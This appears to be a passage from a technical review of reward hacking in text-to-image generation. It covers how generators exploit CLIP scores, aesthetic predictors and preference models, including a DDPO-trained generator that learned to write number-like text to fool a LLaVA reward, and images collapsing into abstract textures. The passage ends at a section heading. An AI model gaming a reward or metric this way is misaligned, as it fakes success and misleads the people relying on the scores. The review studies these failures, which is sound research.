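The image alterations weaken adversarial patterns, which depend on exact pixel positions. Before each update, the program makes several copies of the image, shifts, crops or distorts each one at random, and averages their CLIP scores. FuseDream, for example, relies on this averaging. In the linear example, if neighboring weights are unrelated, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel would reduce its effect from 15 to roughly that of random noise. A visible dog is still recognizable after a small shift, so averaging favors changes that add real content.

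*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) measured how much altered copies help in CLIPDraw, a program that draws by adjusting a set of curves until CLIP scores them as a match for the prompt. CLIPDraw has no generator to keep the result realistic, which makes it a hard test of CLIP's gradients. Ganz and Elad made drawings for 100 prompts, then used two other CLIP models to identify which of the prompts each drawing came from. Guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time. Using altered copies raised the success rate from 2 to 31 percent for one model and from 1 to 70 percent for the other.

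### Adversarially trained CLIP

CLIPAG is the name of Ganz and Elad's own remedy, a version of CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients. They took a finished CLIP model and continued training its image network on attacked pictures:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,\,t)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1.5}\ L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, g(t)\big)$$

For each image $x$ with caption $t$, an attack finds the small change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$ by reducing the similarity between image and caption. Training then adjusts the image network's weights $\theta$ to restore the similarity. The limit of 1.5 on the length of $\delta$ amounts to about one brightness level out of 255 per pixel value, which is weaker than the attacks in most robustness research. Ganz and Elad wanted better gradients rather than maximum resistance to attacks, and feared that stronger attacks would make CLIP forget what it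 had learned. They also left the text network unchanged to keep training stable.

The table shows how often the two other CLIP models matched a drawing to its prompt.

| Network guiding CLIPDraw | Altered copies | First checking model | Second checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Averaging over altered copies helped more than adversarial training, and combining the two worked best. Adding CLIPAG to averaging gained 21 percentage points with one checking model but only 2 with the other. Both checking models are CLIP models, so these results share the weakness of the GLIDE scores. An aesthetic predictor also gave CLIPAG's drawings higher scores, but Ganz and Elad don't report whether people preferred them.

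They then dropped the curves and used CLIPAG to adjust an image's pixels directly, still with altered copies. This produced recognizable pictures, which ordinary CLIP gradients normally can't do. On 100 COCO captions, the pictures' average similarity, measured by another CLIP model, was 36.8, compared with 34.3 when CLIPAG steered a pretrained image generator, which restricted the pixels. But on a larger set of captions, their FID was 42.3 and GLIDE's was 12.2, meaning they were less like COCO's photographs than GLIDE's images were. Ganz and Elad suggest that CLIPAG's colorful, artistic style explains the poor FID.

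### How robust are these networks now?

Salvatore and colleagues showed that the problem remained in 2026. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until a standard CLIP model gave the image a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs usually reach about 0.3 with simple matching prompts, and pure noise already reaches about 0.25. All the optimized images still looked like noise. The method worked equally well for a prompt of random letters.

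They also estimated how many independent directions these images vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the pixels' covariance matrix. $d$ is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation spreads evenly over every direction. It was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 for CLIP's high-scoring images, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a category. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the images that score highly with CLIP for a prompt fill almost the whole space of possible images, so an optimizer never has to go far to find one. The random starting points probably inflate the estimate, since an image that needs only a small change keeps most of its starting noise.

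Adversarial training narrows the gap considerably. On CIFAR10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, $d$ was about 3,060 for an ordinary classifier, about 250 for the most robust ones, and about 10 for real images of one category. One of the most robust classifiers labeled 71 percent of test images correctly under strong attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Starting from noise, the researchers used it to generate recognizable horses, dogs and deer, but the images for most other categories still looked like noise. They got nothing recognizable from a less robust classifier, which labeled 43 percent of images correctly under attack.

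This test is harsher than guidance. The researchers required a confidence of 90 percent, while robust classifiers typically reach only 60 to 70 percent on real images they classify correctly. The optimizer therefore had to exceed the scores of ordinary photographs, without a denoiser to correct its images. The CLIP model they tested also wasn't adversarially trained. Their results suggest that even a robust classifier depends on the denoiser to keep the pictures realistic, but they don't predict how often a guided diffusion model will produce adversarial images.

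## How can an image raise its CLIP score without matching the prompt better?

A high CLIP score mostly means that an image and a prompt seem to be about the same things. For the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", an image might score well because it shows a blue cube under a red sphere, because it contains the words "red cube", or because its colors and textures happen to move its CLIP embedding closer to the prompt's. Some of these shortcuts work even when the optimizer can't access CLIP's gradient. Newer scores based on answering questions about an image or detecting its objects are better for checking how the objects are arranged, but generators can exploit them too.

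### What CLIP has to learn

During training, CLIP computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$ in a batch. Training then minimizes, for each image,

$$\text{loss}_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ii}$ is the similarity to the image's own caption and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. A matching term does the same for choosing an image for each caption.

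During training, CLIP only has to tell an image's caption apart from the other captions in the batch. If the image shows a red cube on a blue sphere and the other captions describe a beach wedding and a bowl of soup, detecting a cube is enough. The loss for that image can then get close to zero even if CLIP ignores which color belongs to which object. If the batch also contained "a blue cube on a red sphere" and CLIP gave both captions the same score, the loss would be at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

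In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two photo collections and had several models match the captions with images. Most models lost little accuracy. Cutting the images into strips or squares and shuffling the pieces had a similarly small effect. A model can therefore do well at the task CLIP was trained on without learning how the parts of a scene fit together.

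### The right objects in the wrong arrangement

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases in which the arrangement does matter. In the relation test, a model is given a photograph and chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps descriptions, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The word-order tests offer the original caption and four shuffled versions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of CLIP, called NegCLIP, by adding swapped captions and similar-looking images to each batch as wrong answers.

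| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP does better than chance on all four tests, but some of the wrong captions are ungrammatical or absurd, so a model could reject them from the text alone. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used computer-generated scenes in which both captions were equally plausible, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose the correct caption 56 percent of the time on scenes of simple shapes, and 50 and 51 percent of the time on two sets of animal pictures.

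Both the image and text embeddings contain information about which color belongs to which shape. A linear classifier trained on the image embeddings alone could identify a given shape's color 96 percent of the time, and one trained on the text embeddings was right every time. But the two networks encode these pairings differently, so the cosine between their embeddings barely reflects them.

These tests vary the caption for a fixed image. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) instead fixed the caption and varied the image, as a generator does. They compared the scores of photographs showing the same two objects in different positions. Across ten CLIP-type models, including the newer SigLIP 2, the correct photograph scored higher 50.2 percent of the time on average when the difference was left versus right. Rewording the captions rarely helped, and nine of the ten models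 stayed near chance even after the researchers searched a million captions for a pair that would work.

Models did somewhat better with "on" and "under", with accuracies from about 50 to 73 percent. Optimizing a score from one of the better models would therefore push a generator somewhat toward putting the red cube on top. With "to the left of", the score would reward drawing both objects but would barely depend on where they were, so it could keep rising while the arrangement stayed random.

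Adding a false detail to a description can even raise its CLIP score. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but wrong detail to short, correct descriptions of COCO photographs, for example turning "a dog" into "a dog on a skateboard". In 509 hand-checked comparisons, CLIP gave the correct description the higher score only 34 percent of the time. When the false detail was a relation, this fell to 28 percent. So if a developer writes longer prompts and the average CLIP score goes up, the generator hasn't necessarily drawn the extra details.

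Fine-tuning has improved results on these tests, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to others. NegCLIP scored 81 percent on ARO's relation test but 45.5 percent, below chance, on Kargi and colleagues' false relations. It seems to have learned to reject swapped captions more than to check relations. Kargi and colleagues trained their own version of CLIP, CS-CLIP, to tell each phrase of a caption from a slightly altered one. It scored 79 percent on false relations, but it averaged 57.8 percent at choosing captions across 16 other similar tests, only 5.8 points above CLIP.

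Researchers disagree about how far such repairs can go. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no embedding space of CLIP's kind can represent everything about a scene's composition correctly. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that small models trained from scratch on controlled scenes learned which attributes belonged to which objects if the training data covered enough combinations. Both could be right, since an ideal space would have to do more than pair colors with shapes.

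Researchers still use CLIP to evaluate images of several objects, although it is bad at matching attributes to the right objects. *Golden RPG* (2026), which presents a method for generating such scenes, reports the CLIP score as a standard metric. It also uses CLIP to test whether each image is closer to its prompt than to a copy with two attributes swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues found CLIP close to chance on this kind of choice, so a poor result could reflect the metric as much as the generator. *Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested CLIP on 100 images that every participant in a user study had judged correct, and found that it struggled to pick the right color for each object. The paper's main results still include average CLIP similarities between images and text.

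### Words in place of the thing

Captions on the web often repeat text that appears in the image, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a package. Reading that text helps match captions to images, which is probably why CLIP learned to do it. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that written words could override the rest of the picture. When they attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Similarly, an image with the prompt "red cube, blue sphere" painted on a wall could get a higher CLIP score without showing either object.

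One generator learned this trick during training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models. In one experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The generator learned to write text resembling the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

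The generator learned this shortcut without using LLaVA's gradient. Some samples presumably contained marks that looked a little like letters and received slightly higher rewards, so training made such marks more common. The text didn't have to be spelled correctly to raise the reward. LLaVA processes images with CLIP's image network, which may be the source of this weakness.

People can easily see this kind of reward hacking, unlike the faint patterns that a gradient can add. But an automatic score won't reveal it if writing in the image raises that score too. Removing every image that contains text would also remove good images for prompts that ask for a sign or a poster.

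### Color and texture

CLIP's training loss depends only on differences between scores. If every $s_{ij}$ in a batch rises by the same amount, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor, and the loss doesn't change. Training therefore doesn't determine what absolute score a good match should get. Even well-matched images and captions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.3, but nothing in the loss prevents an unusual image from scoring much higher.

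In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of a picture of sunflowers to raise its CLIP score for ten prompts at once, each the title and artist of a famous artwork. The average cosine similarity between the picture and the prompts reached about 0.66, compared with 0.3 for a good match. On Hessel and colleagues' rescaled version, these become 1.65 and 0.75. The same altered picture thus outscored ordinary matching images for several unrelated artworks. A picture altered in this way could presumably also outscore matching images for "a red cube on a blue sphere" without showing either object.

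The evidence about how the pictures looked is weaker, because Chen and colleagues relied on their own impression and didn't ask independent viewers. The clearest picture averaged only 0.32, but they judged another, at 0.66, to be nearly as clear.

The high scores also depended on color. Converting the altered images to grayscale lowered their scores by 63 percent on average, while the original images lost only 8.5 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP relies too heavily on color. But CLIP could still match the original images without color, so the altered ones probably contained delicate color patterns that the conversion destroyed.

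A test based on this difference told altered images from originals with 91 percent accuracy. The researchers seem to have set its thresholds on the same images, so it would probably do worse on new ones. An optimizer could also include grayscale copies in its target, but Chen and colleagues argue that it would then lose much of the score.

Another check is to rephrase the prompt. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to photographs of six kinds of animal to lower their CLIP score for the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the animal's name. The changes always lowered that score, but only 65 percent of the altered images scored lower than the originals on richer descriptions written by a language model. When the researchers also compared those descriptions with separate parts of the image, only 29 percent scored lower.

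Zhang and colleagues lowered scores, whereas a generator is optimized to raise them, but their result suggests that changes fitted to one phrase often fail with others. The check works best if the optimizer hasn't used the alternative descriptions. Zhang and colleagues' method lowers the average score over many descriptions to find changes that work for all of them. Rephrasing also wouldn't expose a blue cube under a red sphere, because every version of the prompt would mention the same objects and colors.

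### One model for training and scoring

Before CLIP, many text-to-image systems were trained using the same network that later scored them. The usual score was R-Precision, which measures how often a generated image's own prompt ranks first among 100 captions. A network called DAMSM ranked the captions by how well they matched the image, and several generators also had a DAMSM term in their training loss.

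In 2021, *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, by Park, Azadi and colleagues, used CLIP instead of DAMSM for scoring. CLIP was a held-out metric because none of the three generators tested had trained on it. DM-GAN and ControlGAN had trained with DAMSM, but DF-GAN had not. The table shows results on one set of bird pictures and one of flowers, for captions whose combinations of adjectives and nouns had appeared in training.

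| Images | Generator | Trained with DAMSM | R-Precision, DAMSM | R-Precision, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | DM-GAN | Yes | 64.6% | 53.5% |
| Birds | ControlGAN | Yes | 56.4% | 39.5% |
| Birds | DF-GAN | No | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Flowers | DM-GAN | Yes | 61.2% | 49.1% |
| Flowers | ControlGAN | Yes | 56.1% | 33.2% |
| Flowers | DF-GAN | No | 41.5% | 43.5% |

When the scoring network changed from DAMSM to CLIP, the two generators trained with DAMSM lost 11 to 23 percentage points, while DF-GAN's score moved by less than 4. For flowers, ControlGAN led DF-GAN by 15 points under DAMSM but trailed it by 10 under CLIP. Training with DAMSM may still have brought some real benefit, because DM-GAN stayed ahead under both networks.

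CLIP was more independent than DAMSM, but not much more accurate. Park and colleagues showed people an image and two captions that differed only in their adjectives, and asked which fit better. On four test sets, CLIP agreed with the human choice 52 to 65 percent of the time and DAMSM 48 to 55 percent. An individual person agreed with the others 69 to 82 percent of the time. This choice is hard for CLIP, even though Park and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the bird and flower pictures.

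Developers soon began using CLIP to make images as well, so it was no longer an independent measure. *StyleT2I* (2022) used the CLIP version of R-Precision as its main measure of how well images matched their text. One system it compared, TediGAN-B, makes each image by adjusting a generator's input to increase the image's CLIP similarity to the text. A high score for that system could reflect CLIP's errors, just as ControlGAN's high score had reflected DAMSM's errors. *StyleT2I* also had 12 people rank the images, which provided a check that didn't depend on CLIP.

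### Scores that ask a question

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. *M3T2IBench* (2025), a benchmark for scenes with several objects, describes VQAScore as an improvement on the CLIP score.

The main advantage is that the model processes the words and image regions together. It can compare "red" with the region that contains the cube, whereas CLIP reduces the whole image to one vector before comparing it with the prompt. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's experiments suggest why this matters. They pasted two objects onto a plain background and varied their positions. For nine of the ten models, the final image vector barely indicated which object was on which side. The grid of local features from the same network still revealed the correct relation, out of four possibilities,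 81 to 99 percent of the time.

A model can have the information and not use it. In tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the vision-language model BLIP chose the right attributes 88 percent of the time, far more often than CLIP, but chose the right relations expressed by verbs only 56 percent of the time. It gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81 percent. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that many models that answer questions about images still process them with CLIP's image networks, which fail on some basic visual patterns.

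Some question-based scores multiply a model's probabilities for separate questions about each part of the prompt. If the model gives a probability of 95 percent that there is a red cube and 95 percent that there is a blue sphere, the score is about 0.90. This helps with colors, but the score doesn't measure whether the cube is on the sphere unless another question covers that.

Optimizing for such a score rewards anything that makes the model answer "yes". The turtle pictures are the closest example, since their reward also came from a model that answers questions about images. They don't prove that VQAScore would fail the same way, because it uses a different model and extracts the answer differently. Newer models may count better and detect the trick, but they also read text better, which could make words written in an image affect the score more.

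### Scores that look for the objects

A detector-based score replaces the single judgment with separate checks. For the cube and the sphere, a detector would locate both objects, a color classifier would classify each one's color, and a simple program would compare their positions. If the cube's center is 30 percent of the way down the image and the sphere's is 70 percent, the cube counts as above the sphere. A blue cube under a red sphere fails both the color check and the position check. *Benchmarking spatial relationships in text-to-image generation* introduced VISOR, which measures whether the relation named in the prompt appears in the image.

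GenEval, a widely used benchmark of this type, checks which objects appear in an image, along with their number, colors and positions. Its detector can detect only COCO's 80 categories, which include dogs and skateboards but not cubes or spheres, so GenEval couldn't score this prompt. It uses CLIP to identify colors, but it crops the image to one object at a time, so the other object's color is less likely to affect the result.

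These checks cover only what someone has written into them. A cube floating above the sphere would pass a test for "above" just as one resting on it would, because in both cases the cube's center is higher than the sphere's. A detector also needs only enough evidence to recognize an object, so a badly drawn object can still pass, like the bent tennis rackets in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

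## What happens when an aesthetic predictor is the reward?

Training a generator on the LAION aesthetic predictor tends to give its images a shared, painterly style. If training continues long enough, the requested subject can disappear as well. Researchers have seen images stop matching their prompts both with methods that follow the predictor's gradient and with one that uses only its scores. Following the gradient is much faster, but the experiments so far don't show that it does more damage at the same score.

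### What the predictor rewards

For an image $x$ with the CLIP embedding $f(x)$, the linear version of the predictor computes

$$r(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from about 176,000 human ratings. To raise the score, an optimizer has to move the embedding in the direction of $w$, and that direction is the same for a wolf and a toaster. Anything that went with high ratings, such as a certain kind of lighting, therefore adds to the score of a picture of any subject. In versions that use a small neural network instead, the best direction varies from image to image, but it still doesn't depend on the prompt.

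The clearest bias is toward art. According to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, by Black, Janner and colleagues, the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found the same preference without training anything. They tried many prompt wordings, and the one with the best aesthetic score asked for "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of an animal, with cinematic lighting.

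Whether this bias is an error depends on the use. Many people may well prefer an oil painting of a wolf to a snapshot, but someone who types "wolf" to illustrate a field guide needs an image that looks like a photograph. Hong and colleagues found that the predictor also often scores deformed images above well-formed ones.

### Why the subject can disappear

Fine-tuning on this reward maximizes the average score over prompts $c$ and the images that the generator makes for them:

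$$J = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\big[r(x)\big]$$

The prompt affects which images the generator makes, but not how the predictor scores them. If a painting of a wolf scores 7.0 and a swirl of abstract color scores 7.6, the swirl gets the higher reward even when the prompt is "wolf". A generator that produced the single highest-scoring image for every prompt would maximize $J$, so ideal optimization would produce a generator whose output doesn't depend on the prompt.

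Real training starts from a generator that already draws wolves, and the first changes that raise the score probably affect color, light and brushwork, which leave the wolf in place. Once those changes stop raising the score, removing the wolf may be the next change to raise it. Nothing in the reward prevents this, so the wolf stays in the picture only as long as the generator remains close enough to its original behavior.

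### Policy-gradient fine-tuning with DDPO

Black and colleagues used the predictor to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. A policy-gradient method has to make high-scoring images more probable, but the probability of a finished image is hard to calculate, because many different denoising paths could lead to it. The probability of one denoising step is easy to calculate, since each step draws from a bell curve with a known mean and variance. Their method, DDPO, therefore treats every step as a separate decision:

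1. The generator makes 256 images in 50 steps each, and the program records all the intermediate images.
2. The predictor scores the finished images.
3. The program subtracts the running average score for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If wolves average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a wolf that scores 6.3 gets a value of +1.5 and one that scores 5.8 gets −1.
4. The update makes all the steps behind an image more probable if this value is positive and less probable if it is negative.
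5. After four updates, each on a quarter of the images, the generator makes a new set.

With $A$ for the value from the third step, the basic gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(x_0, c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

DDPO updates the image model without using the predictor's gradient. It also keeps each round of updates small. Once the probability of a denoising step has moved by 0.01 percent in the rewarded direction, DDPO stops pushing it further that round.

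For the prompt "wolf", the average score of 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 training images. Guiding the original generator with the predictor's gradient, without fine-tuning, raised it to only 6.14. Black's team later told Clark and colleagues that a bug had affected the published learning curves for this reward. With the bug fixed, DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. It's unclear whether the bug also affected the wolf result.

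The generator's images changed from natural-looking animals to artistic drawings. The score also rose for 38 animals that weren't in the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. This suggests that the generator learned a general style rather than a separate way to raise the score for each animal.

However, the predictor may not be the only cause of that style. When Black and colleagues used LLaVA's descriptions to reward images that matched their prompts, nearly all the pictures also became more cartoonish or artistic. They suggest this happened because animals riding bikes or washing dishes are more common in cartoons than in photographs, or because simple drawings are easier for LLaVA to recognize.

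They also chose their sample pictures from the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate, so the pictures don't show how far the damage can go. They did publish results for another reward that ignores the prompt, the size of the image file after JPEG compression. The generator trained to make large files eventually lost all recognizable content and produced noise.

### Direct backpropagation with DRaFT and AlignProp

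Clark and colleagues used the same generator and the same 45 animals, but their method, DRaFT, follows the predictor's gradient:

1. The generator turns random noise into a finished image in 50 steps.
2. The predictor scores the image.
3. Backpropagation computes how each pixel affects the score, then traces the effect back through the last $K$ denoising steps. The program treats the image that entered those steps as a constant.
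4. The update changes the generator to raise the score. To save memory, it adjusts only a small set of added weights, called LoRA weights, and leaves the original ones alone.

Setting $K = 50$ traces the effect through the whole process. Clark and colleagues expected this to be the natural choice, but found that cutting it short worked better. The chain rule suggests why:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}\right)\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

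Here $x_0$ is the finished image, and the last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the step that produces $x_t$. The product in the middle has up to 49 factors when $K = 50$ and none when $K = 1$. If each factor increased the gradient by 10 percent, 49 of them would multiply the gradient by about 107. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew sharply with $K$ and that results on the aesthetic reward got worse once $K$ exceeded 10.

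Although training with $K = 1$ is based on only the last step, the new weights operate at every step. When the researchers applied them in only the last few steps, the images changed little. The images changed substantially when the weights were applied for 10 to 20 steps.

A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image twice, removes it in one step each time, and adds up the reward gradients. It trained about twice as fast as $K = 1$ for roughly 10 percent more computation.

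A month later, Prabhudesai and three coauthors published a closely related method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023). AlignProp treats the whole denoising process as one function and maximizes the average reward. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) compares this to backpropagation through time, the usual way to train recurrent neural networks. The team also found that tracing the gradient through every step made the model collapse. They avoided this by choosing the cutoff at random for each update, whereas DRaFT uses a fixed $K$.

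*Text2Stereo* (2025), which uses AlignProp to generate image pairs for 3D viewing, credits the random cutoff with preventing mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images. The cutoff may prevent collapse caused by unstable gradients, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward. Clark and colleagues' methods produced better images at first and then converged on very similar, high-scoring ones, even though most of the variants used a cutoff.

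"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" reports that DRaFT maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. A typical small run had 2,000 updates with four images each, or 8,000 images in total. The paper plots the rise in aesthetic score but doesn't give a final value.

Neither Clark's team nor Black's reports asking people whether the images had become more beautiful. The first stage of training may well have improved the images, as Clark's team judged, but the gain in score doesn't measure how much they improved.

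### How prompt-alignment scores reveal the loss

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, use the term semantic collapse for the loss of recognizable content as a reward rises. The aesthetic score can't detect this loss, so they also scored the images with preference models that take the prompt as input, including ImageReward and HPSv2, and compared the two kinds of score at regular intervals during training. If the aesthetic score keeps rising while the others fall, the images are probably losing their subject as they become better-looking.

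In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 45 animals, Kang and colleagues saw this collapse in DRaFT and in ReFL, the direct method that Xu and colleagues had introduced with ImageReward. Both methods reached high aesthetic scores, but their ImageReward and HPSv2 scores dropped sharply. Samples from successive DRaFT checkpoints show the animals dissolving into abstract textures. Kang and colleagues stopped the comparison when a method reached an aesthetic score of 8.0, and they describe the collapse at that level as severe.

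DDPO never reached comparable aesthetic scores, though its images quickly became less varied. Its lower score is partly a result of shorter training. Each DDPO step took longer, so it had only 500 steps, while the other methods had up to 2,000.

DRaFT did better on SDXL, a larger generator. Its aesthetic score rose from 5.45 to 7.18, while ImageReward went from 0.88 to 0.91 and HPSv2 from 0.28 to 0.27. There was no clear sign of semantic collapse at that point. This fits the idea that images change in style first and lose their subject later, but the two experiments used different generators, so SDXL may just be more resistant to collapse.

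A stable ImageReward score doesn't guarantee that the subject is intact. ImageReward learned from people's overall preferences, so a more attractive picture can keep its score even if part of the animal is missing. A sharp drop is stronger evidence of damage to the subject, because it means the better looks weren't enough to compensate.

### Does seeing the gradient make hacking worse?

Hong and colleagues mention earlier researchers who hypothesized that direct methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have access to the reward's gradient. Those researchers recommended reinforcement learning as a more robust alternative.

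The hypothesis is plausible. For a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers, one for each pixel value, while DDPO gets a single score. Faint patterns that fool CLIP are easy to find by following its gradient, but DDPO can only choose among random samples, which are very unlikely to contain them.

Direct fine-tuning doesn't seem to rely mainly on faint patterns, though. It changes weights that the generator uses for every image, so a pattern has to work on many images at once. Clark and colleagues tested DRaFT with a reward known to be easy to fool. They trained the generator to make pictures of mice and other animals that ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shape but acquired easily visible catlike textures. The failures reported with the aesthetic predictor, such as abstract textures and repeated backgrounds,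 are also visible. DDPO could find these too, since random samples differ in texture and background.

A fair test would compare the two kinds of method at the same aesthetic score. Otherwise, a direct method may look worse only because it has raised the score more in the same number of steps.

Kang and colleagues come closest to such a test in an experiment that limited every method to 15,360 scores from the real predictor. One method, PPO with a KL penalty, was essentially DDPO with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The other two were SEIKO and SQDF, which Kang and colleagues developed. Both trained a copy of the predictor on those scores and followed the copy's gradient, also with a KL penalty. Both also had two versions, which estimated the copy's uncertainty in different ways. The prompts for the final evaluation were six animals that weren't in training, and the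 table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Follows a reward gradient | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | No | 6.63 ± 0.45 | −1.35 ± 1.30 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Yes | 7.49 ± 0.18 | −1.08 ± 0.96 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.80 ± 0.11 | −1.69 ± 0.64 |
| SQDF-UCB | Yes | 7.87 ± 0.15 | 1.10 ± 0.12 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.87 ± 0.11 | 1.14 ± 0.08 |

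The original generator had an aesthetic score of 5.46 and an ImageReward score of 0.93 on the 45 training animals. PPO gained the least on the aesthetic score, yet its ImageReward score was about as bad as SEIKO's. SQDF followed a gradient, gained the most on the aesthetic score, and kept its images close to their prompts. Its ImageReward score was about 2.5 points higher than PPO's, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives a predicted 92 percent chance that people would choose its images over PPO's.

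These results count against the hypothesis but don't settle it. The ImageReward scores for PPO and SEIKO varied a lot over only three runs. PPO trained on real scores, while the other methods relied mostly on imperfect estimates of them. The KL penalties had different strengths, and SQDF differs from SEIKO in more than its penalty. SEIKO traces the gradient back through a random number of steps, as AlignProp does. SQDF takes a single denoising step from a half-finished image, uses a second network to predict the finished picture, and passes the gradient back through that prediction. It also gives less weight to the early, noisy steps.

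Policy-gradient methods clearly don't prevent reward hacking on their own. All the reward hacking that Hong and colleagues found came from reinforcement learning, although they didn't compare it with a direct method.

Kang and colleagues' tests of different SQDF settings give some evidence about the effect of optimization speed, because they all use the same kind of gradient. In one test, SQDF trained more often on stored high-scoring images. The aesthetic score rose faster, and once it passed 7.0, prompt alignment was lower than in the ordinary version at the same score. More aggressive optimization can therefore do more harm even when the score and the kind of gradient are the same, though the training images also differed.

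When SQDF weighted early and late denoising steps equally, the aesthetic score rose more slowly at first, but alignment still fell significantly. Part of that fall may be due to the higher aesthetic score this version eventually reached. Kang and colleagues blame the early steps, where the prediction of the finished image is least accurate and the reward's gradient is therefore least reliable.

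## What happens when a human-preference model is the reward?

A preference model learns from people's choices and takes the prompt into account, so it should be harder to game than an aesthetic predictor. Generators trained to maximize such a model's score improve in some ways, and in one study people preferred the tuned versions to the original. But this training can also produce garish colors, weaker matches to the prompt and deformed objects, sometimes while scores from other preference models are still rising.

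### Training data and networks

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, introduced a new preference model and compared its training data with that of the older ones.

| Model | Built on | Images | Comparisons | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 50,000 | 137,000 | Annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | 638,000 | 584,000 | App users |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 434,000 | 798,000 | Annotators |
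| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users |

BLIP, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. Qwen2-VL is a larger vision-language model that can answer questions about a picture. The three older preference models learned mostly from the output of Stable Diffusion and its variants. The newest generator in HPSv2's data is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Today's generators therefore make images unlike most of those training examples, even before fine-tuning. HPSv3's data adds newer generators and about 58,000 high-quality photographs.

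HPSv3 matched people's preferences on 76.9 percent of the test pairs from its own dataset, compared with 65.6 percent for PickScore, 65.3 percent for HPSv2 and 58.6 percent for ImageReward. On ImageReward's test pairs, it led HPSv2 by only about 1 percentage point. Much of the improvement seems to come from the larger network, because a CLIP model that Ma and colleagues trained on the same data reached only 63.5 percent on HPSv3's test pairs.

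HPSv3 also predicts a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of a single number. An image that leads by 1 point normally has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, but only about 62 percent if each score has a standard deviation of 2. The spread lets training account for choices that annotators could easily have made the other way.

### How a color bias could arise

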